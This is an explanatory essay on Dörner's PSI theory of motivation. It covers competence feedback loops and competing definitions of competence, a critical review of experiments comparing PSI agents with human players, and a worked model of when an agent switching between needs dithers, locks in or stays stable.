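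Failure can start a loop that reinforces itself:

1. The engine fails to find water, which lowers its competence. Its continuing thirst lowers competence further at every time step.
2. Lower competence reduces the expected success of every plan, including the good ones.
3. The engine gives up its memory searches too early and misses routes it could have found.
4. It stays thirsty, and its competence falls again.

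Arousal can speed up this loop. Thirst and the competence deficit both raise it, the resolution level drops, and rough plans fail more often.

The same failure therefore starts one loop that restores competence and another that destroys it. Which one prevails seems to depend on how much competence is left. Dörner and colleagues write that low competence sends the engine out on adventures only if competence is not too low. Uncertainty likewise leads to exploration when competence is fairly high and to flight when it is low. An engine that flees to familiar ground regains some certainty, because its predictions come true there. It can recover if that ground has water. Otherwise it learns nothing about where to drink, and its thirst keeps lowering its competence.

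Success can reinforce itself too. Meck takes this idea from the psychologist Norbert Bischof. In Bischof's model, people who feel in control satisfy their needs more easily, which makes them feel more in control. In Dörner's engine this upward loop slows down, because a skilled engine has smaller deficits and so gains less competence each time it satisfies one. The downward loop doesn't slow in this way, because larger deficits cause more failure signals. A designer can limit the damage with a rule like Volkmer and Alsabah's, which still counts half of a plan's success probability when the competence tank is empty, so a good plan never becomes worthless. MicroPsi's blended competence, by contrast, does fall to zero.

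Failure also changes how firmly the agent holds on to its goal, though the versions differ on this. In MicroPsi, lower competence reduces focus, so a rival goal can take over with a smaller lead. If the agent then turns back from the pond for oil and completes neither trip, competence falls further and focus weakens again. This can lead to *dithering*, switching between goals so often that none is served well. Weaker focus can also be useful because it lets the agent leave a goal it cannot reach. Meanwhile, thirst keeps growing, and the rising strength and urgency of the water goal increase focus again. Whether the agent ends up staying with each need for more or less time depends on the relative sizes of these effects.

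In Dörner's engine, unmet needs raise arousal, which strengthens the focus on the current goal. Its more likely fault is *lock-in*, staying with one goal even when another need has become critical or the goal is out of reach. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents also tend towards lock-in, but for a simpler reason. Low competence shrinks all their motive strengths while their threshold stays at 0.02. In the example above, the threshold is about 6% of the winning score when competence is full and 12% when it is low.

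### What counts as competence?

All of these loops depend on what fills the competence tank, which the theory leaves partly open to interpretation. Dörner and Starker write that an agent with low competence should avoid problems that are too difficult, but should also try to master problems it could not master before. These instructions lead to different tasks unless the agent can tell which difficult problems it is able to solve.

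Psychologists have found a similar ambiguity in self-determination theory, a widely used theory of human motivation by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan that also includes a need for competence. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, analysed its main texts and found three meanings of competence: having any effect, even an unintended one (*effectance*), performing well at a task (*task performance*), and improving one's skills (*capacity growth*). They then wrote two of these as formulas, where *s*(*t*) is the degree of success at attempt *t*:

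- task performance: competence satisfaction = *s*(*t*)
- capacity growth: competence satisfaction = *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − 1)

An agent that scores 0.9 twice in a row gets a satisfaction of 0.9 from the performance formula and 0 from the growth formula. An agent that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gets 0.3 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The performance formula therefore always favours the easiest task, while the growth formula favours the hardest task the agent can learn and makes the agent move on once its progress slows.

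The evidence on people is similarly mixed. They report more competence when tasks are easier, yet many choose extremely difficult video games and keep playing after repeated failure. Deterding and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires partly explain this mismatch, since nearly all their items measure performance and hardly any measure improvement. They also cite a study in which people chose freely between tasks in an online game. The model that best fit those choices combined performance, growth and the reduction of uncertainty. People may therefore respond to more than one kind of competence.

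Engineers have built versions of these needs in *reinforcement learning*, a method in which agents learn from numerical rewards. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) separates motivations based on prediction from those based on competence. These roughly match Dörner's certainty and competence. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) matched existing reward formulas to the three meanings above and to a fourth, *skill use*. For effectance, they chose a system that rewards an agent for changing its surroundings, with a smaller reward each time it returns to the same situation. For skill use, one of their examples rewards an agent when it can tell from its situation which of its skills it is using.

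Another of their examples, CURIOUS, controls a simulated robot arm that learns to move cubes. It chooses between types of task by *learning progress*, the change in its recent success rate:

probability of choosing a type = *ε* / *N* + (1 − *ε*) × |its progress| / sum of |progress| over all types

*N* is the number of types, and *ε* is the share of choices the system makes at random. Suppose the agent's success rate has risen by 0.3 on one of two types and fallen by 0.1 on the other, and *ε* is 0.2. The system then chooses the improving type with probability 0.7 and the declining one with probability 0.3. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to skills it is losing.

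Lintunen and colleagues found that learning progress could represent skill use, task performance at a suitable difficulty, and growth in the strength of a skill. It remains unclear how doing well at a chosen task, acquiring additional skills, and effectance relate to one another. The formulas also showed that an agent must be able to distinguish its own effects from other changes in its surroundings and tell its skills apart, conditions that the verbal theory leaves out. These correspondences are proposals, and the researchers call for experiments with people and machines to test them.

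PSI's competence tank combines different meanings of competence. Wrecking a telephone box fills it through effectance, the agent's ability to affect its surroundings, while reaching the pond fills it through task performance. MicroPsi adds capacity growth, so acquiring a skill also satisfies the need. The distinction matters most once an agent has mastered its routes. If competence means performance, each trip to the pond refills the tank and gives the agent a reason to keep to its routine. If it means growth, the same trips add nothing, and the agent soon has a reason to leave that routine.

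## Does the theory predict what people do?

Dörner's group tested PSI theory by having people and PSI agents play the same game. Their totals were often similar, but this supports the theory less than it might seem, because an agent can reach the same totals as a person while behaving differently, and because the researchers could adjust their agents until the results matched.

### The island as a game

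Detje's *„Insel“* describes the game and prints the players' instructions. Players sit on a ship off a volcanic island and steer the robot James by mouse. Gauges show the robot's thirst, hunger and damage. Players earn 20 pfennigs for each nucleotide they collect and lose five nucleotides for each robot they wreck. In the agents' version, the PSI program controls the robot.

The conditions for people and agents differ in one important way, although Detje regards them as identical. Thirst is one of the agent's own urges, while a human player only reads it from a gauge. A breakdown means a fine of one mark for the player, who may find it worth paying.

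Dörner and Starker compared 20 people, who played for two hours, with 20 agents that ran for an equivalent period. Each agent had its own "personality", a set of parameters such as how steeply its arousal rises as a need grows. The comparison used eight totals. Elkady (2006), in *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities*, a Bamberg dissertation that Dörner supervised, gives averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

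| What the measure counts | 20 people | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful moves from one place to another | 267 | 327 |
| Failed attempts to move | 351 | 297 |
| Places visited | 64 | 70 |
| Breakdowns from lack of water or fuel, or from damage | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Approaches to an object, such as a bush or rock | 292 | 258 |
| Successful manipulations of an object | 319 | 213 |
| Failed manipulations | 277 | 241 |
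| Nucleotides found | 82 | 81 |

People and agents found almost the same number of nucleotides, but the agents moved more and made a third fewer successful manipulations. Detje had found a similar difference in an earlier experiment, reported in *PSI plays "island"*, which compared 29 people, who played for an hour, with 19 runs of the program. The people visited 31 of the 45 places on average and collected 39 of the 80 nucleotides, while the agents visited 29 places and collected 42 nucleotides. But the agents changed places much more often and manipulated objects far less. Detje concluded that people prefer to explore what they can already see, while PSI tends to go and look somewhere else.

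This difference could matter for the choice between needs. The totals don't show whether an agent that leaves a place early is dropping a goal that a person would have kept or pursuing the same goal with a different search method.

### How much does a correlation of 0.88 show?

Dörner and Starker report a canonical correlation of 0.88 between people and agents, and describe the two as in good accordance. A canonical correlation weights the measures in two sets so that the weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. With many measures and few cases, this produces high values even when the two sets are unrelated. If the calculation paired 20 people with 20 agents on all eight measures, random numbers would usually have given a result above 0.9, so 0.88 would be no evidence of agreement.

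A plain correlation between the two columns of the table avoids this problem and comes to 0.93. But it is also flawed, because the eight measures have very different sizes. Anyone who plays for two hours will make hundreds of moves and wreck only a few robots, so almost any two players will have similar profiles.

Elkady's other results show that these correlations do little to distinguish one set of agents from another. He also ran three single sets of parameters 20 times each, compared the results with the same 20 people, and found canonical correlations of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.89. Agents that all shared one personality therefore matched a varied group of people at least as well as agents with 20 different personalities did. The agents with the 0.89 correlation averaged 603 successful moves, more than twice as many as the people.

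Elkady had designed those agents to imitate four players who put the robot's survival first. The plain correlation between the agents' averages and those of the four players is about 0.75. It is 0.84 with six other players, who put nucleotides first and largely neglected the robot, so the survival agents resembled the wrong group more closely. One set of agents that he designed to put nucleotides first did better, correlating 0.96 with its own group and 0.88 with the survival players.

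### Different people, different priorities

The players' strategies are more informative than the correlations, because they show which needs people chose to serve. Elkady studied 40 players, mostly students, over four half-hour sessions. Half of them played on an island with renewable resources and half on one where resources ran out. He sorted the players into four groups by how they played:

| Strategy | Players | Nucleotides found | Breakdowns |
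|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotides first | 14 | 106 | 8.5 |
| Balance between motives | 16 | 80 | 5.2 |
| Survival | 5 | 69 | 2.8 |
| Stereotype (repeating routines without a clear main goal) | 5 | 45 | 7.4 |

Suppose a thirsty robot stands next to water and a tree that may contain nucleotides. According to Elkady, a survival player drinks first. A player who puts nucleotides first searches the tree and, if there are none, may hurry on to the next place without drinking. A balancing player drinks, then searches the tree.

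PSI theory can represent these differences as different weights. In the agents that put nucleotides first, hunger, thirst and nucleotides each had a weight of 1. In the survival agents, the weight for nucleotides was 0.6 and that need also grew more slowly. But Elkady chose these weights to fit how the people had played, so the theory described their priorities without predicting them. Some of the behaviour may have a simpler explanation in the rules of the game. A player whose robot was wrecked lost only five nucleotides and got a new robot, so a player could neglect the robot's thirst on purpose.

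Elkady also varied how long the agents ran, between 500,000 and 2,000,000 program cycles, to allow for people's different playing speeds. An agent that runs longer does more of nearly everything, so adjusting the run length is another way to bring its totals closer to a person's.

Even with this freedom, Elkady's agents imitated individual players only roughly. One player found 64 nucleotides in 56 places, while the agent built to imitate that player found 104 in 82. Another player visited 37 places and made 674 failed manipulations, while her agent visited 88 places and made 281. Elkady nevertheless concluded that the agents had produced the same strategies as the two players.

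The selection threshold, the parameter that matters most for switching between goals, is especially hard to assess. The dissertation lists identical settings for the two agents, although the text describes the second agent's threshold as very low. One chapter attributes a high threshold to the second player, at least while she was exploring objects, but the next chapter attributes a low one to her. A stricter test would have set each agent's parameters from the corresponding player's first session and then predicted the other three sessions.

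### The BioLab comparison

An earlier study, Bartl and Dörner's *Comparing the behaviour of PSI with human behaviour in the BioLab game* (1998), involved less fitting. Players ran a simulated laboratory that produced electricity and heat from sugar-beet molasses. They had to discover the effects of ten catalysts and avoid contamination. Sources that satisfied a need ran out after repeated use.

According to Elkady's summary, 19 people played for an hour and the program made 19 runs. Bartl and Dörner varied the agents' settings at random within a range, mainly their memory capacity and how far ahead they planned. They cut off the agents' records at the average number of actions people took in an hour. The final scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. The share of actions that had an effect was also similar in average and spread.

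With only 19 players on each side, a real difference in scores could easily fail to reach significance. The similar variation is better evidence, since random settings make it harder to tailor agents to particular people. The agents could not match the most successful players, though. According to Elkady's summary, this was because the agents lacked language and self-reflection. During the game, people sometimes changed how they thought and planned, which the program could not do.

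### Agents with fixed arousal and resolution level

Dörner and Starker also used their 20 agents to test whether emotion is useful. They ran the same agents again with two modulators, arousal (readiness to act) and resolution level (precision of thinking), fixed at a medium value. They compared the two sets of runs using *t*-values, which express the difference between two averages relative to the variation within the groups. With groups of this size, a *t*-value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

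The agents with normal modulators broke down less often (*t* = −7.96) and found more nucleotides (*t* = 14.62). They also made more successful manipulations (*t* = 20.33), fewer failed ones (*t* = −2.71) and more successful moves (*t* = 2.92), but they visited fewer places (*t* = −3.05). The groups did not differ significantly in failed moves or approaches to objects. Katrin Hille, a doctoral student, had earlier obtained a similar overall result with a forerunner of the program.

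These large effects show that adjusting arousal and resolution level helped the agents on this island. Dörner and Starker did not compare the fixed agents with people, so the effects don't show that people work in the same way. They also don't report trying other fixed values, so the medium value may simply have suited the agents badly.

The test also provides little evidence about switching between goals, because Dörner and Starker do not list the selection threshold among the parameters they fixed. In Dörner's engine the threshold depends on arousal, so constant arousal may have held it steady too. But they report neither its value nor how often the agents changed goals. The fixed agents could have broken down more often because they switched goals too readily, stayed too long with one goal, or mistook useless objects for useful ones.

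### Reading needs from speech

Researchers might be able to infer what a player wanted from his own words, though not from counts of moves and breakdowns. Güss and colleagues inferred needs for certainty and competence from the remarks of the man fighting simulated forest fires. For example, they inferred a need for competence when he said he was in trouble. They interpreted his anger as a rise in arousal and a fall in resolution level, which would explain why he didn't consider his options carefully. They could not infer anything about thirst, hunger, pain, sexuality or affiliation.

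However, the same words can fit several theories. At one point the man says, "Guess I'm not clear how to get trucks right to the fire." Güss and colleagues use this sentence as evidence of the needs for certainty and competence in PSI theory, esteem in Maslow's theory, and achievement in psychologist David McClelland's theory, so it can't favour one of the three. Güss and colleagues do derive some testable predictions, for example that people with strong needs for both certainty and competence will check their surroundings more.

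### Order and timing

The rule for selecting motives is about when an agent changes goals, which neither the total time spent on each goal nor a single remark can show. Two players could each spend 60 steps on water and 60 on nucleotides, with one changing goal once and the other every five steps, 23 times in all. Only the second player may be dithering, but their totals are the same.

Dörner came closer to testing this in a 2003 study that Elkady summarises. He plotted players' reaction times over the first half hour of the game, colour-coded by kind of action. The experimenters had rated one player as very emotional and another as "cool". The cool player spent longer stretches on a single object and on travelling. Dörner imitated the emotional player with an agent whose arousal rose quickly, and judged the overall patterns to be similar. The comparison covers only a few individuals. It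 also compares kinds of action, which don't identify the need being pursued, since a long drive may be a search for water, for oil or for both in turn.

The island game could support a better test because Detje's program logs the player's actions and the changes in the robot's needs. Researchers could use these records to estimate the strength of each motive at every step, then check whether people switch when the formula predicts they will. They would have to estimate the players' certainty and competence separately, because the game has no gauges for them.

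### Reasons for confidence, and harder tests

Detje explains in *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* that the group trusted its model because the program's results came close to people's on many measures, and because systematic changes to the modulators produced systematic changes in behaviour. He also writes that changing these parameters can exactly reproduce the results of very different people on the most important measures. Elkady's later attempts with individual players fell well short of that. Even if the claim were true, it would give the theory limited support, because a program that can match any player doesn't rule out any behaviour.

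Detje also argues for PSI on the basis of its scope. ACT and Soar, two leading computer models of human thought, can pursue goals, but their programmers have to supply those goals. PSI includes an account of where goals come from. This is a good reason to develop the theory, though it doesn't show that the account is correct.

These experiments provide even less support for affiliation. Detje planned to study it by giving the agents a tank for legitimacy signals. Elkady describes the resulting experiment, in which agents could get these signals by kissing a teddy bear on the island. The experiment compared agents with other agents, not with people. Elkady's human players could also visit the teddy, but those who put nucleotides first ignored it because they were in a hurry.

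The group knew it needed harder tests. *Der Aufbau einer komplexen Umwelt für den Multi-Agenten-Betrieb und Hybridgesellschaften*, by Gerdes and Detje, describes a plan for an island that people and PSI agents would share. The people would say which of the others were human, and if they did no better than chance, the agents' behaviour would count as sufficiently human. Gerdes and Detje also wanted to find out whether the agents behaved too uniformly even when their parameters varied, which a comparison of averages cannot reveal.

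Nearly all of this evidence comes from Dörner's own group, but Güss and colleagues cite two studies by Vollmeyer and Rheinberg that give some independent support for the role of competence. Vollmeyer and Rheinberg found that people's confidence in mastering a complex task, and their fear of being incompetent at it, predicted how much they learned. PSI theory would predict this, because an agent with low competence gives up its searches early and avoids exploring. But other theories of motivation would too, and a link between confidence and learning does not show that people choose between their needs by multiplying urge by expected success.

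## When does the choice between needs settle, and when does it flip back and forth?

The island experiments compared totals, so they show little about how the choice between needs changes over time. However, the selection rule is explicit enough that we can calculate this. The size of the leaks, the speed of refilling and the selection threshold determine how long an agent stays with one need and whether its tanks run dry.

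### Four outcomes

An agent with two leaking tanks has to keep changing goals if it can only refill one at a time, so switching alone doesn't mean it is unstable. Real animals also alternate. In *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, biologists tested fruit flies for five minutes at a time. Flies covered in dust mostly groomed, starved flies spent much of the time feeding, and flies that were both dusty and starved alternated between the two. This is *useful alternation*, in which the agent stays with each need long enough to reduce it and returns to the other before it becomes critical.

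A *dithering* agent also alternates, but too fast. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, distinguish primary actions, such as eating, from secondary ones, such as finding food and walking to it. A dithering agent spends so much time on secondary actions that it has too little left for primary ones. The number of switches per hour is therefore a poor measure of dithering, because the time lost also depends on how far the agent has to walk. Twenty switches may be harmless if the pond is next to the sunflowers, but ruinous if they are at opposite ends of the island.

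*Lock-in* is the opposite fault: the agent switches too late or not at all.

Finally, the deficits may *grow without limit*. Either dithering or a lack of capacity can cause this. For example, if two tanks each lose a litre an hour and the engine can take in only one and a half litres an hour, no selection rule will keep both of them full. If the tanks have a fixed size, the growth ends when a tank is empty.

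### A model with two needs

The following model is a new calculation, not a published result, and it is much simpler than any working PSI agent. Levels run from 0 to 1. At each time step:

- the leak adds *h* to both deficits;
- the agent takes *g* off the deficit it is currently serving;
- the strength of each motive is *k* times its deficit, where *k* stands for expected success and any weight;
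- the agent switches if the rival motive is stronger than the current one by more than the threshold *t*.

The deficit that the agent is serving falls by *g* − *h* per step while the other rises by *h*. The difference between them therefore changes by *g*, and the difference in motive strength by *kg*. Just after a switch, the new motive leads by *t*. It keeps control until it trails by *t*, so its lead has to change by 2*t* in all:

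dwell time = 2*t* / (*kg*)

The leak does not appear in this formula because it raises both deficits equally.

Now suppose that each switch costs *T* steps of travel, during which the agent serves neither need. A full cycle consists of two stays and two journeys. In that time each tank gains *g* × dwell time and loses *h* × 2 × (dwell time + *T*). The deficits stay bounded only if the gain at least matches the loss, which means that

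dwell time ≥ 2*hT* / (*g* − 2*h*)

If *g* is no larger than 2*h*, no dwell time is long enough, and the agent lacks the capacity for both needs.

Most leaks in Volkmer and Alsabah's agents are close to 0.005 per step, so *h* = 0.005 is a reasonable choice. With that and invented values of *g* = 0.05, *k* = 0.5 and *T* = 10, the minimum dwell time is 2.5 steps and the minimum threshold is about 0.031.

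| Threshold | Dwell time in steps | Change in each deficit per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6 | +0.036 | both deficits grow |
| 0.031 | 2.5 | 0 | the deficits neither grow nor shrink |
| 0.05 | 4 | −0.06 | both needs recover |
| 0.5 or more | unlimited | none, as there is no cycle | lock-in |

The last row follows from the size of the tanks. A deficit can't exceed 1, so no motive can be stronger than 0.5, and no rival can lead by more than 0.5.

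An agent that acts in whole steps can't serve a need for exactly 1.6 steps. With a threshold of 0.02 and equal deficits at the start, it serves each need for two steps at a time, and each deficit still grows by 0.02 per cycle. If the need it is serving starts out slightly worse than the other, it can settle into a pattern of three steps instead, and the deficits shrink. Near the minimum threshold, a small difference in the starting deficits can therefore determine whether they grow or shrink, so a designer would want a threshold well above the minimum.

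Volkmer and Alsabah found that a threshold of 0.02 was enough to stop their agents from fluttering. This seems to contradict the table, but their agents get most payoffs in one lump when a plan succeeds. A successful food trip, for example, adds 0.2 to the energy tank, as much as the tank loses in 40 steps. The threshold only has to keep the agent on course until it reaches the food, and both deficits grow at about the same speed on the way. The model applies to needs that an agent refills gradually, such as by charging a battery or sucking up water, where the threshold also has to keep the agent at the source.

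Network engineers have met the same condition in data centres. The optical switches that Wang and Javidi (2015), in *Adaptive Policies for Scheduling with Reconfiguration Delay*, studied can carry no traffic while they change from one set of connections to another. Waiting packets play the part of a deficit. The queues stay bounded only if

1 − (delay / average time between changes) > load

The load is the share of capacity needed to handle the traffic. In the two-need model it is 2*h*/*g*, or 20%, so the agent has to spend at least a fifth of its time refilling tanks. If each stay lasts 2.5 steps and each journey takes ten, the agent spends exactly a fifth of its time refilling.

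### How large can the threshold be?

Recovery can't continue for ever, because a tank can't be more than full. With a threshold of 0.05, the two-need agent settles into a cycle in which each deficit rises to 0.15 and then falls to zero. The peak has two parts. The rival's deficit has to reach *t*/*k* before the agent leaves a full tank, and it grows by a further *hT* on the journey:

peak deficit = *t*/*k* + *hT*

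With a threshold of 0.25, the deficit peaks at 0.55. With a threshold of 0.475, it peaks at 1, so the tank is empty just as the agent arrives. Between 0.475 and 0.5, the agent still sets off, but too late. The upper limit on the threshold is therefore slightly lower than the one in the table, and lower still if running low already does damage. Keeping the deficit from passing 0.6, for example, requires a threshold of at most 0.275.

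Longer journeys raise the lower limit and reduce the upper one. In this example, the limits meet when a journey takes about 89 steps, and beyond that no fixed threshold keeps both tanks from running dry.

A large threshold also wastes time. At 0.25, the agent fills its tank in about 12 steps and then waits there for another 78, until the other need is strong enough to make it switch. A designer could avoid the wait by removing the threshold once a tank is full.

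If travel takes no time, the lower limit disappears. An animal then does best by always serving its larger deficit, according to the model in Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*. The two deficits soon become equal, and from then on the animal alternates as fast as it can. This extreme dithering is optimal because no time goes into walking. When food and water are some distance apart, the same rule wastes time on walking. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments in which several species made longer visits and switched less often when food sources were further apart, as the formula for the minimum dwell time would suggest.

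Marshall and colleagues' own remedy is *cross-inhibition*, in which each motive weakens the other in proportion to its own strength. If this effect is strong enough, the gap between the leading motive and its rival grows even when the deficits are nearly equal, so the agent persists without a separate threshold. They scored each setting by the squared deficits that remained when an interruption ended the bout at a random time. For every travel time and interruption rate they tried, the best settings included strong cross-inhibition. A broad range of settings scored within 3% of the best, so the exact strength hardly mattered. However, they set the leak to zero, so their results don't show whether cross-inhibition keeps deficits bounded over a long run.

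### What changes when competence falls

In the two-need model, a general loss of competence lowers *k* for both motives. Suppose *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in an agent with a threshold of 0.05 and a dwell time of four steps. What happens next depends on the threshold:

- If it stays at 0.05, the dwell time doubles to eight steps.
- If it falls in proportion, to 0.025, the dwell time remains four steps.
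- If it falls faster, say to 0.0125, the dwell time shrinks to two steps, which is below the minimum, and the deficits grow.

With a fixed threshold, losing confidence can even stop an agent from dithering. The agent with a threshold of 0.02 would stay with each need for 3.2 steps instead of 1.6, and its needs would recover. But the upper limit on the threshold also halves. An agent with a threshold of 0.3 works at full competence, with a peak deficit of 0.65, but locks in when *k* falls to 0.25.

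How long a failing MicroPsi agent stays with a need depends on how its programmer scales focus, which does not respond to competence alone.

Losing confidence in only one kind of plan has a different effect, because the agent balances motive strengths rather than deficits. If its plans for finding water are half as likely to succeed as its plans for finding oil, its water deficit will tend to stay about twice as large as its oil deficit. The agent permanently neglects the harder need, even though it switches regularly between the two and never locks onto one.

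### Ratios, logarithms and squares

A designer could instead make the threshold a ratio, so that a rival has to be, say, 20% stronger than the current motive. General competence multiplies both sides of this comparison and cancels out. The dwell time is then roughly 2*rd*/*g*, where *r* is the required lead (here 0.2) and *d* is the average of the two deficits when the agent switches, so it grows with the deficits. At an average deficit of 0.1 the agent stays for less than one step, and at 0.5 it stays for four. It therefore switches often while its tanks are nearly full. Its deficits grow, and it switches less often as they do. With the numbers above, the growth stops at an average deficit of about 0.31.

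Dörner's logarithmic urge has a similar effect. A fixed difference between two logarithms corresponds to a fixed ratio between the accumulated deficits, so his engine should also switch less readily as both needs get worse. Competence doesn't cancel in this case, because it multiplies the logarithms, not the deficits themselves.

Wang and Javidi proved that a threshold of this general kind works for their switches. Their scheduler changes connections only if the best alternative leads by more than

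(1 − γ) × (weight of the best alternative)^(1 − δ)

The weight is the number of packets waiting for the connections in question, and γ and δ are constants between 0 and 1. The threshold grows with the backlog, but less than proportionally. As the queues lengthen, the scheduler changes connections less often, until the changes take up little enough time for it to keep up with the traffic. This works without advance information about the traffic or the delay. *Heavy Traffic Queue Length Behavior in Switches with Reconfiguration Delay* (2017) explains that without such a threshold, a scheduler that always picks the heaviest queues can fail at loads it could otherwise handle, because it doesn't account for the time each change takes.

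In Wang and Javidi's simulations, smaller values of δ gave shorter queues, all the way down to zero. Their proof does not cover a δ of zero, which makes the threshold a pure ratio. The test used a γ of 0.1, so at a δ of zero the scheduler kept its connections until their weight had fallen to a tenth of the best alternative's, which is far more persistent than a 20% rule.

The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to a PSI agent. A queue can grow for a long time before the scheduler catches up, but an engine's water tank will be empty well before then. Even a bounded queue may be very long, according to the 2017 article.

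Squaring the urges, as MicroPsi does, has the opposite effect to a ratio. Motive strength is now *k* times the squared deficit. Near a common deficit *d*, a small difference between the two deficits changes the difference in strength by 2*kd* times as much, so the dwell time is about

*t* / (*kdg*)

The agent switches between needs faster as both get worse. With a threshold of 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, it stays with one need for ten steps when both deficits are 0.2, five steps at 0.4 and 2.5 at 0.8. It has to stay for at least 2.5 steps to keep the deficits from growing, so it recovers only when they are below 0.8. Above that level, it switches too often to keep up, which raises both deficits and makes it switch even faster. A test that starts with full tanks might never reveal this fault.

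A threshold that grows with the deficits could remove the tipping point. Wang and Javidi extended their result to weights that are powers of the queue length. When the weights are squared queue lengths, the threshold has to grow faster than the backlog but more slowly than its square. MicroPsi's focus rises with the strength of the current goal, but whether it rises fast enough depends on MicroPsi's settings.

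### A goal the agent cannot reach

In the model so far, the engine always finds what it came for. If the pond has dried up, the engine's water deficit and its urge to drink both keep growing while it stands there. Only a fall in expected success can make it leave, and the faster expected success falls, the sooner it leaves.

In this invented example, the engine has a water deficit of 0.8 and estimates its probability of success at 0.9. For oil, the deficit is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.8. Each attempt to drink takes ten steps, during which both deficits grow by 0.05 (up to a maximum of 1), and the threshold is 0.05. The table compares an engine that multiplies its estimate by 0.7 after each failure with one that multiplies it by 0.9.

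| Failed attempts | Strength of oil motive | Strength of water motive, fast learner (× 0.7) | Strength of water motive, slow learner (× 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.29, leaves for oil | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.48 | | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.52 | | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.56 | | 0.48, leaves for oil |

The fast learner leaves after 30 steps and the slow learner after 60, when its oil deficit has reached 0.7. An engine whose estimate doesn't fall never leaves, because its water motive reaches 0.9, while its oil motive can't exceed 0.8 even with an empty tank.

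The estimate can fall only if the agent notices that it has failed. An engine that waits for the pond to fill may never register a failed attempt. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents avoid this with definite stopping points. For example, an agent that asks its neighbours for food counts the plan as a failure if nobody has helped after five steps. Rohlfshagen and Bryson propose another safeguard, where an interruption such as a food source disappearing can make the agent compare its goals again instead of pursuing the old one to the end.

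Volkmer and Alsabah give new experience a weight of about 0.3 when their agents update a success estimate, which matches the fast learner if a failure counts as zero. But their rule averages this estimate with the level of the competence tank, which drops by 0.3 after each failed trip to a known food area. An agent with a competence level of 0.9 and a success estimate of 1 starts with an average of 0.95. After three failures, the failing plan's average is about 0.17, but an untried rival's average has also dropped, to 0.5, which makes it harder for the rival to beat the threshold.

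The fast learner can still return to the dry pond after leaving it. Its oil motive weakens as it fills its oil tank, and once its oil deficit is below about 0.32, a water deficit of 1 is enough to send it back, even with its low estimate. Such visits are useful if the pond might have filled in the meantime. Each further failure makes them rarer, and after nine failures in all, the water motive is too weak to exceed the threshold even when the oil tank is full. If rain then refills the pond, the engine will die of thirst without checking it. A designer therefore has to make the estimate fall quickly enough for the agent to leave, but recover over time so that it occasionally checks again.

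### Errors in the urge readings

The two-need agent has no reason to turn back halfway to the pond, because both deficits grow equally on the road. But if its sensors are imperfect, a wrong reading can reverse the decision. The agent compares its motives at every step, so this could happen at any of the ten steps in a ten-step journey.

If each reading of a deficit can be wrong by up to *e*, and the errors vary from step to step, the threshold has to be at least 2*ke* to rule out such reversals. In the worst case, one set of errors triggers a switch too early and the opposite errors then undo it. With a *k* of 0.5, a threshold of 0.02 is enough for errors of up to 2% of the tank, and 0.05 is enough for errors of up to 5%. Averaging several readings would also help, but it would slow the response to a real emergency.

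Some randomness is useful. Without it, an agent with two equal deficits, halfway between food and water, has no basis for a choice. Marshall and colleagues had to start their simulated animal with slightly unequal deficits to avoid this deadlock. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a choice between two equally accessible spouts, one with liquid food and one with water. The mice chose the same reward many times in a row, then suddenly switched at moments that appeared random. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the size of the needs did.

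Richman and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to this behaviour and to brain recordings. The model works like a ball in a hilly landscape. Hunger and thirst shape the valleys, the ball tends to stay in its current valley, and noise occasionally pushes it into the next one. A PSI agent with a large threshold and noisy readings would behave somewhat similarly. Its needs would influence how often it switches, but nobody could use them to predict exactly when.

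### Adding a third need

A third need leaves less time for each of the others. If it leaks at the same rate and its source lies ten steps from both existing sources, the minimum dwell time rises from 2.5 steps to about 4.3. The agent also leaves each source sooner, because two other needs now compete with the current one, and one of them is usually already close to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the average dwell time drops from four steps to three, so the agent that recovered with two needs fails with three. It would need a threshold of at least 0.071. A designer who adds a need to a working agent may therefore have to raise the threshold.

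Total demand is also a less reliable guide with three needs. *Pinwheel scheduling* is the mathematical problem of fitting recurring tasks into a calendar when each day has room for one task and each task has its own deadline, such as at least once in every three days. Total demand is the sum of the shares of days that the tasks require. No schedule can meet a total above 1. *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (2026) shows that tasks with a total of at most 1 can always be scheduled if they have no more than two different deadlines.

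With three different deadlines, there may be no order of actions that meets them all, even if the agent has time to spare. Suppose an agent has to drink at least every second step, refuel at least every third step and recalibrate a sensor once in every hundred. These actions take up only about 84% of its steps. But the agent has to drink immediately before and after it recalibrates, which makes three steps in a row without refuelling, so it misses the refuelling deadline.

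When switching carries no penalty and each visit fills a tank completely, serving the largest deficit keeps every deficit bounded, however many needs there are. Kuszmaul (2022), in *Bamboo Trimming Revisited*, studied this as a gardening problem. Bamboo plants grow at different speeds, by a total of 1 unit a day, and each day a gardener cuts one of them to the ground. Kuszmaul proved that if the gardener always cuts the tallest, no plant ever reaches a height of 4. A rule based on deadlines guarantees a maximum height of 2, the lowest that any rule can guarantee. It ignores plants shorter than 1 and cuts whichever of the others will reach 2 soonest. This supports MicroPsi's practice of calculating urgency separately.

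The result depends on each refill being complete, like cutting a plant to the ground. If the gardener can remove only one unit of height a day, always cutting the tallest plant lets the plants reach heights that increase with the number of plants. Other rules can still keep the heights within a fixed limit.

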